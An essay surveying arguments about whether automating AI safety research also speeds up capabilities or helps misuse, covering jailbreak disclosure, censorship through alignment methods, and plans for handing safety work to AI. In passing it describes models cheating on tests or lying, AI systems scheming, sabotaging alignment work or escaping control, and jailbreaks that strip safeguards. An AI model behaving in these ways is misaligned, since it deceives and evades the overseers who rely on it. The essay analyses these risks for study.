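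These examples extend the objection beyond Soares's model. Even if Greenblatt is right that AI will shorten theoretical research, faster-thinking advisers won't let a country ratify a treaty ten times as fast. Greenblatt himself would ideally like an international pause of around 20 years.

### Conjecture and the case for careful acceleration

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, published in February 2023 by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues more generally against speeding up AI. It accepts that extreme circumstances might justify advancing capabilities to help alignment. But it says the case must be overwhelming, not just plausible, because money and prestige already encourage people to find arguments for capabilities work, and any one group can go ahead without the others' agreement.

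Conjecture is particularly concerned about small advances made early. It argues that AI progress looks exponential for long periods, so a slight increase now can bring a lethal system significantly closer. If every alignment researcher dismissed their own contribution to this progress as too small to matter, the contributions would add up.

How much time an advance uses up depends on whether it raises capability once or keeps speeding up progress. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a single discovery that raises it by 10% brings every later milestone forward by about seven weeks. That shift stays the same even as the difference in capability grows. If the discovery instead made progress 10% faster from then on, a milestone ten years away would arrive about eleven months early. Conjecture's warning is therefore most serious for tools that keep speeding up research. An automated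 researcher might do this if a company also used it on capabilities.

Conjecture also rejects the argument that people should bring out the hidden abilities of existing models so that they don't surprise anyone later. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years, only a small group knew about it. Once it became public, AI companies trained models to use it, which made them considerably more capable. Conjecture concludes that the delay before it became public slowed progress, and that revealing hidden abilities early is just another way of advancing capabilities.

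In the comments, Conjecture said it worried about accidental spillover but was most concerned about people who deliberately advance capabilities and justify this as help for alignment. Its objection therefore applies more strongly to training a better AI researcher than to using an existing model for safety experiments. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind and at CHAI, a university research center, disputed the claim about incentives, saying that capabilities work had not been more heavily rewarded in their experience. They also thought alignment researchers had put more effort into the arguments for caution.

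A reply on LessWrong defends careful acceleration. It argues that slowing down can also backfire, as when Prohibition in the United States strengthened organized crime. It favors advances that make society adapt in ways that improve safety.

In one thought experiment, a heavy pendulum hangs between two buttons. Pushing it into the blue button wins $1 million, while hitting the red one, which is slightly lower, wins nothing. The player has ten minutes and can't push the pendulum straight up to the blue button. The solution is to swing it back and forth, even though each swing also takes it toward the red button. A player who refuses to swing it may panic near the end, push too hard and slip.

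A real example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its developer released openly. The author thinks the release carried little danger but taught people how capable AI had become and made them take faked images more seriously. The author suggests doing something similar with language models by giving them to security testers who already have permission to attack a company's systems, so that organizations learn to defend themselves.

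A commenter replied that this strategy requires AI developers to know where the red button is and to be able to stop in time, and that they can do neither. The author answered that people can choose what to accelerate, and doubted that Stable Diffusion had made AGI noticeably more likely. Conjecture's post had already questioned whether developers can make such choices reliably, since they have no good theory of which capabilities are safe in which model.

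The reply is a reasonable argument for showing the public what AI can do when the demonstration adds little risk. It is a weaker argument for automating research. People adapted to Stable Diffusion because they could see and use it, but an automated researcher working inside a company could speed up AI progress without giving the public anything to react to.

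## The objection that better alignment tools also help people who misuse AI

An alignment tool could do harm even if it had no effect on the pace of AI development. Someone running a fraud or a propaganda campaign wants what any other user wants, a system that understands the request and carries it out reliably. Alignment research helps produce such systems. If automation makes that research easier, more people can get an AI that does exactly what they want, including people who want to do harm.

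### The bad principal problem

Guest and colleagues describe a bad principal problem, where the principal is whoever an AI system is aligned with. One of their examples is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. Better alignment makes the system more helpful to that government. It also makes accidents less likely, and fear of accidents might otherwise have deterred the government from using the system at all.

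This objection doesn't apply to much of the misuse of AI. A company that sells access to a chatbot trains it to follow the company's intentions, which usually include refusing to help with crimes. If a customer asks for help with a weapon, a chatbot that is better aligned with the company is more likely to refuse. Alignment therefore reduces misuse by customers while giving more power to the company and to any government that controls it.

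This protection against customers only works while the company controls the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model and become its new principal. Guest and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which researchers removed most of a model's safety features using consumer-grade computers and only hundreds of dollars. Even so, they list the bad principal problem last among four ways that alignment work could backfire, ordered roughly from most to least expected harm.

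### Takeover risk and misuse risk

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine the problem for AGI, meaning AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. An AGI with goals its designers didn't intend may seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal, and could take control from humanity. If the AGI instead does what its designers or users want, they could use it to dominate everyone else. Techniques that lower the risk of an AI takeover may therefore raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

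Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that the danger of misuse follows from the definition of alignment, since a fully aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree that it follows from the definition alone. In principle, an AGI could be aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, which would leave no outsiders to exploit. Alignment also comes in degrees, so an AGI might be aligned enough to prevent a takeover but not enough to give anyone precise control. They admit that a partly aligned system might instead both seek power and help someone commit a single catastrophic act.

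Kinds of alignment also differ in whether the system keeps up with its principal's changing goals. An AI that shares only a person's current goals is harder to use for a long plan, because the person will want to change the plan along the way. Once the person's goals change, the AI is also misaligned, and the risk of a takeover returns. An AI that follows the person's goals as they change avoids this problem but is more useful for elaborate misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind of alignment current techniques produce.

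They call the effect of alignment work on misuse a "contingent empirical question" and look for an answer in existing techniques. Training a model on people's preferences makes it more helpful and honest, and so more likely to give accurate answers to dangerous questions. Training it to be harmless makes it less likely to give such answers, but users keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. Representation engineering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activity, can make the model less honest as easily as more honest. It requires access to the model's internals, so for now developers are better placed to abuse it than ordinary users.

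Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably do raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They reason that an AI has to be predictable and useful before anyone can carry out a catastrophic plan with it. They acknowledge that this is speculative and that they cover only a few techniques. They also don't estimate the size of the effect, which helps determine whether a technique is worth using. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technique cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 6% and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 5%. The technique would still be worth using, even though it makes misuse much more likely.

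For this reason they don't recommend giving up on alignment. They want every technical alignment paper to include a short assessment of whether its technique would help irresponsible or malicious people. They also want safety evaluations to cover misuse by a model's own designers and by people who steal its weights. They propose a research program, "worst-case AI safety", to look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over an AI's behavior. One candidate is robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behavior stable under unusual or hostile inputs. They expect many social measures, such as reducing competition between developers, to lower both risks.

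An unaligned system can be misused too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves mention specialized AI systems that can predict new, highly toxic chemicals. A chemist with bad intentions needs such a system only to make good predictions, not to share any goals. Their argument is more convincing for misuse that takes many steps, such as seizing control of a country, because an unreliable AI would probably ruin the plan.

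### Alignment methods as a censor's toolkit

While Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are mainly concerned with future systems, Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that governments and companies already use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge it. They match the main stages of controlling a language model with possible abuses and reported cases.

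| Method | Intended use | Possible abuse | Reported case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data before training | Keep out unsafe content and personal information | Keep a model from learning certain facts or views | Chinese companies filter out "problematic" information and compile lists of forbidden keywords |
| Training the model on preferences or written guidelines | Make it helpful and teach it to decline harmful requests | Teach it one group's views and make it refuse to discuss others | China's internet regulator reportedly requires 5,000 to 10,000 test prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party |
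| Adding hidden instructions or output filters to a finished model | Block harmful answers | Change the model's slant or block answers at short notice | Elon Musk's company changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok after he objected to some of its answers |

Data filtering takes the most money and expertise and changes a model most deeply. Hidden instructions cost almost nothing, but their effects are superficial and can be hard to predict. Some of the changes to Grok also led it to praise Hitler.

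The Chinese cases are the strongest evidence. Rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values", and chatbots such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. Some Western models also give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state censorship has shaped the Chinese text available for training.

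In other cases the method is unconfirmed. Journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal, and Ball and Hackemann presume that a filter was responsible. Keyword lists and hidden instructions are also simple enough for a censor to devise without help from alignment researchers. The cases therefore show that people abuse these methods, but not how much worse the abuse gets as alignment research advances. Ball and Hackemann also discuss the objection that governments have other ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models, which China has done.

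They nevertheless oppose halting alignment research. They cite reported suicides linked to missing or faulty alignment, and expect models without safeguards to be much easier for criminals and terrorists to use. They also think alignment will matter more as AI systems act with less supervision. They instead want independent auditors to see how companies align their models, standard tests for censorship and political bias, and enough competition that users can switch to another model.

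Like Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, they want researchers to write seriously about how others could misuse their work. Many leading AI conferences already ask for a social impact statement, but an analysis of statements from a major conference in 2020 found that most authors addressed the question superficially. The main text of Chen and colleagues' paper on automated alignment researchers contains no assessment of misuse, although they published their code.

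### What automation adds

These works concern alignment methods in general. Anyone arguing against automated tools also needs to show that automation would give malicious people something they can't already get.

The objection has a precedent in Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. It automated only one part of alignment training, replacing much of the human feedback with feedback from an AI that follows written principles. Even so, its developers acknowledged that it would make it "easier to train pernicious systems", as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note.

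Chen and colleagues automated much more of it. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on an automated audit of ten alignment failures to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. The best attempt used about 2,400 training examples, while published training recipes for other models use hundreds of thousands or more. The audit covers only those ten failures, so it doesn't show that Sonnet 5 can replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment work.

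A censor, like a capabilities team, could have an automated researcher optimize a different score. China's list of prompts that a model must refuse is already much like a benchmark, and the automated researcher could look for the training data that produces the most refusals. In experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model refuse harmless questions. With the same check, a censor could get a model that avoids forbidden subjects but stays helpful on everything else. This is the fine-grained control that worst-case AI safety is meant to avoid. Nobody has reported such an experiment.

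Censors may not need automated alignment research. Chinese companies built their filters and refusals with human engineers, and a government can afford to keep paying them. Small groups have less money, but by 2023 they could already strip the safeguards from a downloaded model for a few hundred dollars. Automation would matter more to a small group that wanted something harder, such as a model that is generally accurate but subtly misleading on one topic.

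Automating safety research could also reduce the number of people involved. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the risk of misuse by designers depends partly on the designers' morals. A project that needs three engineers instead of 100 gives fewer people the chance to refuse or to warn the public. An automated researcher might also refuse, unless its owner had trained it not to.

The main reply is that safety research includes preventing misuse. Two of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues' agents reduced were compliance with jailbreaks and prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document. Automated research on these problems makes models harder for criminals to misuse.

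A method that makes refusals harder to bypass may work regardless of what the model is refusing to do. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian argument that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", because they let people under repressive governments get information that a model would otherwise withhold. A tool that closes jailbreaks would block these people as well as criminals. Whether it does more good than harm depends on who chooses what the model refuses.

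### Tools that search for a model's weaknesses

Some safety tools search for inputs that make a model misbehave, so that its developer can fix the problem. Until the developer does, an attacker can use the same inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that takes a few examples of a newly discovered failure and automatically creates a test that reliably triggers it. They also want the test to be hard for the model to recognize as a test. Researchers need these features to measure a failure properly, but the same features would help an attacker.

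Attackers can already bypass AI safeguards without such tools. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes research that combined simple, publicly known techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. It also cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Britain's AI Security Institute found that safeguards had improved but that testers could still bypass them in every system it examined, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). If attackers can find weaknesses anyway, a developer that refuses to search for them mostly prevents itself from learning about them.

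Software companies have faced this problem for decades. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately, the company gets a few months to fix it, and the researcher then publishes. Since 1988, a coordination center called CERT/CC has taken in reports, arranged fixes when a flaw affects several companies, and published advisories afterwards. This process gives attackers little warning and stops companies from keeping flaws secret forever.

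AI companies have only partly adopted this system. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies' programs for chemical, biological and nuclear risks require confidentiality agreements that can stop a researcher from warning other developers about a shared weakness. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated response.

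Flaws in AI models also differ from ordinary software bugs. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that they are often harder to pinpoint because data shapes a model's behavior, but can be easy to exploit. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines of code, whereas a model may have no single faulty part. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

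The speed of these fixes affects whether automated searches do more good than harm. A tool that finds 1,000 weaknesses in a week helps a developer that can block most of them with one update. If each weakness needs its own fix, the developer builds up a long list of unfixed weaknesses that would be valuable to a thief. Searching before release is safer because outsiders can't yet use the model. The risk is greatest for models that people can download, since the developer can't repair copies that others already have.

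## The case for automating safety research anyway

Most people who want to automate safety research accept that their tools could do some harm, but they think leaving the work to humans would be more dangerous because AI companies are already automating capabilities research. Transformer reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say their most advanced models have contributed to their own development. It estimates that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 by 2025. Companies fear that if AI begins to improve itself while safety work still depends on so few people, humanity will get "left in the dust", as Greenblatt puts it.

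### The reasoning behind the alignment MVP

In 2022, Leike suggested that a complete solution to the alignment problem might be too hard for human researchers to find unaided. He proposed that they aim for an easier goal, an "alignment MVP", which is an AI system good enough at alignment research, and trustworthy enough, to help find the rest of the solution. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts or have access to the open internet, and it could be useful without revealing everything it knew. Leike expected these limits to make it easier to align than a fully general system.

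The plan depends on people recognizing good alignment research when an AI produces it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023, Leike still considered recognizing such research easier than producing it. He has also argued that if people can't evaluate alignment proposals even with AI help, they can't tell which human proposals to adopt either. That is true, but human researchers produce far fewer proposals, and their colleagues have longer to debate each one.

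### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

In 2023, OpenAI made this idea a company project. Leike led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. They aimed to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, by mid-2027, and OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Leike said the team would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and ask it to work out the rest of the problem. He expected it to begin by improving the alignment of its successor, which would then do the same for the next system.

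The team planned to automate one type of task at a time rather than replace employees one by one. Leike wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because the work left to humans limits how much gets done. The same staff can complete 100 times as many projects if people do 1% of the work on each, but only ten times as many if they do 10%.

Some of these tasks, such as writing and running experiments, are ordinary machine learning work, which Leike expected the wider field to automate anyway. He wanted his team to automate the work specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve human oversight of AI. He wasn't trying to make models smarter, since many other people already were. The plan therefore largely avoids the criticism that applies to training better AI researchers, although an AI that is good at choosing alignment experiments might also be good at choosing others.

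The team also had to know whether it could trust the result. An automated researcher with its own goals might recommend techniques that gave it more power. Leike wanted to check for this with methods that weren't used to train the system, such as interpretability.

Leike also wanted to measure whether a model reports the problems it can detect. Researchers would take a computer program and create a second version with a subtle bug. They would train one copy of the model to tell the two versions apart and ask another copy to critique the faulty one. Suppose the first copy identifies the faulty version 95% of the time, but the critiques mention the bug only 60% of the time. Leike calls this difference the discriminator-critique gap. It would mean that the model can detect many bugs that its critiques leave out, so people shouldn't rely on it to check another AI's work.

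Filan asked whether the automated researcher would contribute to recursive self-improvement. Leike said it would have to, because the loop also requires better alignment. He thought very rapid progress was reasonably likely. In that case, people could keep up only by using automated researchers that did "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week".

Leike also argued that if automation helped both fields equally, alignment would benefit more because it is the smaller field. This is true if both fields get the same number of AI workers. But a tool that triples every researcher's output leaves the ratio between the fields unchanged, as one critic of OpenAI's plan had pointed out. That critic counted about 100 capabilities researchers and 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI. Adding 1,000 AI workers to each group would increase the alignment group from 30% to about 94% of the size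 of the capabilities group. But OpenAI would have to give both groups the same amount of computing power, despite its commercial reasons to favor capabilities.

The Superalignment team collapsed well before its deadline, without finding out whether its plan would work. Leike is now at Anthropic. The collapse is little evidence against automated alignment research as a method, but it shows that a company can announce such a plan and not see it through.

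### Leike's view in 2026

Leike has become more optimistic. In a January 2026 post, *Alignment is not solved*, he says he grew nervous early in 2025 about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Several models trained heavily with it had cheated on coding tests or lied, and he wrote a memo about the problem for his colleagues at Anthropic. He now says the memo "didn't age well".

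Leike bases this mainly on automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved greatly on these audits between May and November 2025. Fairly simple changes to the training data and rewards nearly eliminated one kind of failure, harmful behavior by models acting independently. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. He admits that models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, though he thinks this explains only a small part of the improvement.

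Leike still considers the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem. Current methods work partly because researchers can read and understand what a model has done. He argues that researchers don't have to solve the problem themselves if they have a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Since alignment research is their own field, they should be able to follow what such a model is doing.

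Leike thinks Anthropic is getting close. He says Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code, running standard experiments mostly on its own and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Managers willing to give up a quarter must believe the tools make the remaining staff at least a third more productive, since three people would have to do the work of four. Those willing to give up a tenth must believe the gain is at least about 11%. These are opinions about older models, but they suggest a much smaller gain than Leike eventually hopes for.

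Research with no clear measure of success may be an obstacle to automation, and Leike's team made little progress on it in 2025. He doesn't think automation necessarily depends on overcoming this obstacle, because researchers can already measure progress in many areas of alignment. If models lack good judgment about which ideas to pursue, he suggests letting them try many and replicate the most interesting results several times. A commenter objected that closely related models may share subtle errors of judgment that could affect every stage of the work, from writing code to choosing what to plot. Repeating an experiment with the same model wouldn't reveal such an error.

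### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Carlsmith uses two feedback loops to explain the danger of leaving safety research to humans. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help make AI more capable, and the improved systems then help even more. In the safety loop, people use AI systems safely to get better at handling more capable ones. The most capable AI in existence must not be more capable than people know how to make safe. The safety loop can help by raising that limit, or by holding back the capabilities loop through better risk assessment and coordination.

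In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith calls letting automated capabilities research run at full speed while safety work waits for "slow, scarce humans" a recipe for disaster, unless alignment turns out to need little work. Refusing to automate safety research would leave automated capabilities research running and give up the best chance of keeping pace with it. Carlsmith also wants companies to slow down, but he doubts that the world will manage a long global pause. If the pause is short, how much people can do with the extra time depends on how fast safety research moves.

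He also argues that the alignment MVP is a better target than solving everything with human labor. If people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build an aligned system only as good as themselves, since that is no harder, and it would help them finish sooner. If they couldn't solve the whole problem, they might still manage to build this weaker system. Carlsmith points out that in capabilities research, nobody expects humans to build superintelligence without help from earlier AI.

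This comparison covers difficulty and speed but leaves out side effects. Building the MVP could bring dangerous AI closer, and a project that used only human researchers would avoid that risk. Carlsmith does list this spillover among the practical concerns about using AI for safety, along with the risks that it will make people complacent or distract them from slowing down.

Under his proposal, people would review the automated research while it continued and step in only when they found a problem. Even if the research never solved alignment, it might produce evidence that the problem was too hard, which would help persuade companies and governments not to build superintelligence.

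Carlsmith expects that an AI capable of escaping human control would also be capable of expert alignment research, in part because it would eventually need to align its own successors. Some company would therefore probably have a capable automated researcher for at least a short period before control was lost. The company could still waste that period by investing too little in alignment research, or the AI could secretly sabotage the work.

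A post on Anthropic's alignment blog gives a related reason not to wait. Gaining a deep understanding of early AGI systems could take many years, but the author expects people to start using them sooner because regulation is weak, competition is strong and the systems would be very useful. The author thinks researchers can probably "muddle through" without that understanding. A critic could reply that Anthropic is one of the companies whose competition makes waiting difficult.

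### Safety work per unit of capabilities progress

In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic says that automating alignment research will help safety research "keep pace" as AI begins to build itself. The following invented figures show how a tool could help safety research keep pace even if it also sped up capabilities research.

Suppose people initially do one unit of safety work for each unit of capabilities progress, and AI then makes capabilities research four times as fast.

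| Situation | Speed of capabilities research | Speed of safety research | Safety work per unit of capabilities progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only capabilities research uses AI | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A tool also triples the speed of safety research | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| The tool adds 10% to the speed of capabilities research | 4.4 | 3 | 0.68 |
| The tool triples the speed of capabilities research as well | 12 | 3 | 0.25 |

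With 10% spillover, people still do more than 2.5 times as much safety work per unit of progress as they would without the tool. The tool stops helping only if capabilities research reaches 12 times its original speed. More generally, a tool raises the ratio whenever it speeds up safety research by a larger factor than capabilities research. But even a good tool may not restore the original balance, and in this example the ratio never gets back to 1.

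The result depends heavily on how much the tool helps safety research. If it made that research only 20% faster, which is within the range the managers' answers imply, the ratio with 10% spillover would be 0.27, hardly better than 0.25.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for a larger gain on problems with existing benchmarks. They gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to devise methods for reducing the same alignment failures the AI agents worked on, and the best automated methods did better. The agents did not improve when they started from the humans' ideas. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could search for up to 48 hours. It also covers only one kind of alignment work, so it doesn't show that AI could triple the speed of the whole field.

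The ratio also leaves out calendar time, which is the basis of Soares's objection. Suppose dangerous AI is 12 units of capabilities progress away. If only capabilities research uses AI, dangerous AI arrives in three years, and people have done three units of safety work. With the tool and its 10% spillover, it arrives about three months earlier, but people have done 8.2 units. Many researchers would accept that trade, but not someone whose treaty or theory needed the full three years. If spillover instead raised capabilities research to 12 times its original speed, dangerous AI would arrive after one year. People would still have done three units of safety work, the same ratio as without the tool, but they would have lost two years. Anyone who values the time itself should therefore reject the tool at spillovers well below this break-even point.

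The ratio also doesn't account for the quality of the work. In the example with 10% spillover, people contribute one of the three units of safety work and AI contributes two. If half of the AI's work is useless, the ratio falls from 0.68 to 0.45. The tool still helps as long as more than 5% of the AI's work is useful, provided the rest is merely useless. Work that is wrong but convincing can do much more damage, because it might persuade a company to release a dangerous system.

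Anthropic acknowledges several gaps in its evidence about quality. No benchmark exists for some rare or recently discovered failures. The company also didn't test whether the improvements last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which many commercial models undergo.

### Safety techniques that companies would adopt anyway

Defenders of dual-use work also argue that spillover can help a safety technique spread. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money or time needed to build an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one, or the performance lost by doing so. A company in a competitive market has a reason to avoid techniques with a high tax, however well they work.

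Leike told Filan that this matters less for an automated alignment researcher, which has to be useful to its own team but doesn't have to compete for customers. The team could train it on small steps that people judge one at a time, even if another method would make it more capable.

Products sold to customers do face this competition. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a LessWrong post, recommends looking for techniques that make models both safer and more useful. Companies would adopt them out of self-interest, without a law or a campaign. The post's main example is RLHF, which made GPT-4 better aligned and much more useful than it was before this training. In the best case the post describes, a technique would eliminate the risk of catastrophe and improve capabilities so much that every company trying to build AGI would have to use it.

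Several commenters doubted that RLHF is such a technique. It combines training to answer questions, which makes a model more useful, with training to refuse dangerous requests, which makes it slightly less useful to customers. The combination can make a model more useful overall, but a company could still keep the profitable question-answering training and drop the refusal training.

Another commenter objected that RLHF makes AI more valuable and so encourages companies to build and deploy more of it. In the commenter's example, developers can use RLHF to train a system that detects spambots, but they can also use it to train more persuasive spambots, which the commenter thought was easier. A technique could therefore make each model behave better and still leave society worse off.

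The post replied that the world is moving toward more powerful AI regardless of what safety researchers want, so companies should get their improvements from techniques that also reduce risk. This argument works if the technique replaces another route to the same capabilities. If a company would otherwise have found an equally profitable method a month later, using the safer one does almost no harm to the company or anyone else. If the technique instead makes a product possible years earlier, its safety benefits have to make up for the product's early arrival.

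The authors also accepted that such techniques may not make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. They want researchers to look for techniques whose safety benefits are inseparable from their usefulness, and they think many remain undiscovered. RLHF doesn't clearly meet that standard. Fixes like those from Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, which leave general capability roughly unchanged, would be easy to adopt, but customers wouldn't demand them for their own sake.

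### Whether fear of spillover paralyzes safety researchers

Some defenders think that worrying about spillover has itself become harmful. The title of one LessWrong post satirizes this worry, "I would have solved alignment, but I was worried that would advance timelines". (Timelines are forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive.) Almost any finding about how AI works might help someone build it, so a researcher who avoided every such finding would have little left to study, and one who kept them all private would get little help from colleagues. Meanwhile, people working on capabilities would continue as before.

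Critics of dual-use research can answer that the joke's narrator knows the work would have solved alignment, whereas real researchers have to choose between projects that may achieve nothing. A researcher who drops a project with a high risk of spillover isn't paralyzed if they move to a safer one that is about as promising. The critics also ask for less than the joke implies, since Soares accepts some spillover and Conjecture is mainly concerned about people who advance capabilities on purpose.

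*The case for a negative alignment tax* cites a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research with "some probability" of also advancing capabilities, which suggests that few think any such risk rules out a project. One commenter pointed out that even a tiny risk counts as some probability, so a very cautious researcher could also disagree with the statement. The survey therefore can't show how many people have abandoned a useful project because of a moderate risk.

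The participants also overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capabilities work. Some researchers may therefore be holding back work for fear of disapproval that most of the field wouldn't express.

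## The case for building the tools only under conditions

Some researchers think the dual-use objection is partly right but still want AI to do safety research. They would build the tools only if developers limit which skills they improve, how much of the thinking AI does, who gets access, how much computing power goes to capabilities, or how fast AI advances. These conditions address different parts of the risk, and developers can combine them.

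### Improving only the skills that favor safety

Greenblatt and Stastny give a detailed version of this condition in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). They consider the point when people hand almost all safety work to AI systems, which would then align their own successors, manage risks from other AI projects and make most strategic decisions. They would much prefer to have more time first, and they warn that a rushed handover "poses huge risks". But they think a rushed handover is probably the best option for a developer that can't get more time.

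Much of this work has no quick test of success. An AI might have to judge whether a safety method will still work on a much smarter model, or whether a rival's progress justifies taking more risk. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want developers to make AI better at reasoning about messy conceptual questions, making strategic judgments, foreseeing safety problems, and working out what is true when feedback is poor. They expect companies to neglect these skills because improving them brings little short-term commercial benefit.

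One proposal is to train AI systems on tasks that require this kind of judgment but that people can still score, such as forecasting. Developers would test which training carries over to safety work and then do more of it. They could also train one narrow skill to a very high level, such as writing proofs in a branch of mathematics that a safety project relies on.

The aim is to change the order in which abilities arrive. Suppose AI could take over safety research in month 24 and overpower its developers in month 30. If special training brought the first date forward by three months and the second by one, people would have eight months instead of six to use the AI for safety research, although the dangerous system would arrive a month sooner.

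Greenblatt and Stastny would hand over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed. Less capable systems are easier to oversee, easier to contain during testing, and less likely to scheme by pretending to share their developers' aims while pursuing their own. They would also do less damage if stolen. The first systems to receive the handover wouldn't need to be smarter than the best human experts, since they might run more than 30 times as fast. They could then investigate whether to hand over to something smarter.

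A developer might want to wait for a more capable system because it would finish the work sooner. Greenblatt and Stastny answer that people need at least a few months to make a handover safe, so a system that works at 500 times human speed would save little time overall compared with one that works at 20 times. The time saved depends on how much work there is. Five years of human work would take three months at 20 times human speed and about four days at 500 times. With three months of preparation, the slower system would finish after six months and the faster one after just over three. Their argument is stronger if the first system has only a small job, such as deciding whether it is safe to build the next one.

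Greenblatt and Stastny accept that their plan could speed up AI development in general. They mostly advise against making AI more generally useful, because success would clearly accelerate AI progress. They might make an exception late in the transition, if developers had no other way to remove an obstacle to safety work.

They also have no solution if the skills needed for a handover would make AI extremely powerful. Some safety questions have little data, so an AI might have to learn from limited evidence as efficiently as the best human experts do. If developers gave such an AI far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, it could quickly become superhuman in many fields. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that a handover won't require this ability, but they aren't confident.

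Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) led to a debate about this problem. "Slop" is work that looks convincing but is wrong. Demski fears that companies will adopt sloppy safety measures designed by AI and continue building more powerful systems. He wants researchers to develop and share methods that make AI reason more reliably, even though these would very probably improve capabilities too.

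One commenter imagined a trade in which work on making AI less sloppy brings safety-relevant abilities forward by three days and dangerous ones by one. Another commenter thought the ratio was one to one. They argued that the main thing AI still lacks before it becomes dangerous is the ability to understand complicated subjects correctly, and that curing slop would provide it. They added that safety researchers who only wanted less sloppy AI could get it by waiting six months. This commenter did support tools that don't help AI gain that ability, such as LessWrong's JargonBot, which explains technical terms.

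The same commenter also doubted that getting better reasoning early would give people longer to use it before superintelligence. It would do so only if something else, such as a shortage of computing power, were holding AI back now but would matter less later. If better reasoning arrived while chips were scarce, safety researchers could use it for some time before anyone had enough chips to build superintelligence. The commenter thought developers already had more than enough computing power, so superintelligence would follow better reasoning by about the same amount of time whenever better reasoning arrived.

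Demski replied that better reasoning has a benefit besides time. Current systems can do very well on tasks that people can easily test but fail badly on slightly different ones. People don't notice where the drop begins, so they trust AI too far. If AI reasoned better, its abilities would fall off more gradually, and it might recognize its own blind spots. But he accepted that this helps only if companies listen. He agreed that if they would continue even when their own AI doubted that continuing was safe, sharing almost any insight useful for capabilities would be a bad idea.

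The three-to-one and one-to-one ratios are both guesses. If narrow skills generalize as critics expect, the true ratio is probably closer to one to one, and this condition would provide little protection.

### Keeping humans in charge of the thinking

Developers could also build better tools for human researchers instead of a better autonomous researcher. *Cyborgism* (2023) proposes training alignment researchers to think with language models without handing tasks over to them. It focuses on base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants. If someone asks a base model a question, it might continue with an answer, more questions or a short story. It easily loses track of the subject and has no stable goal.

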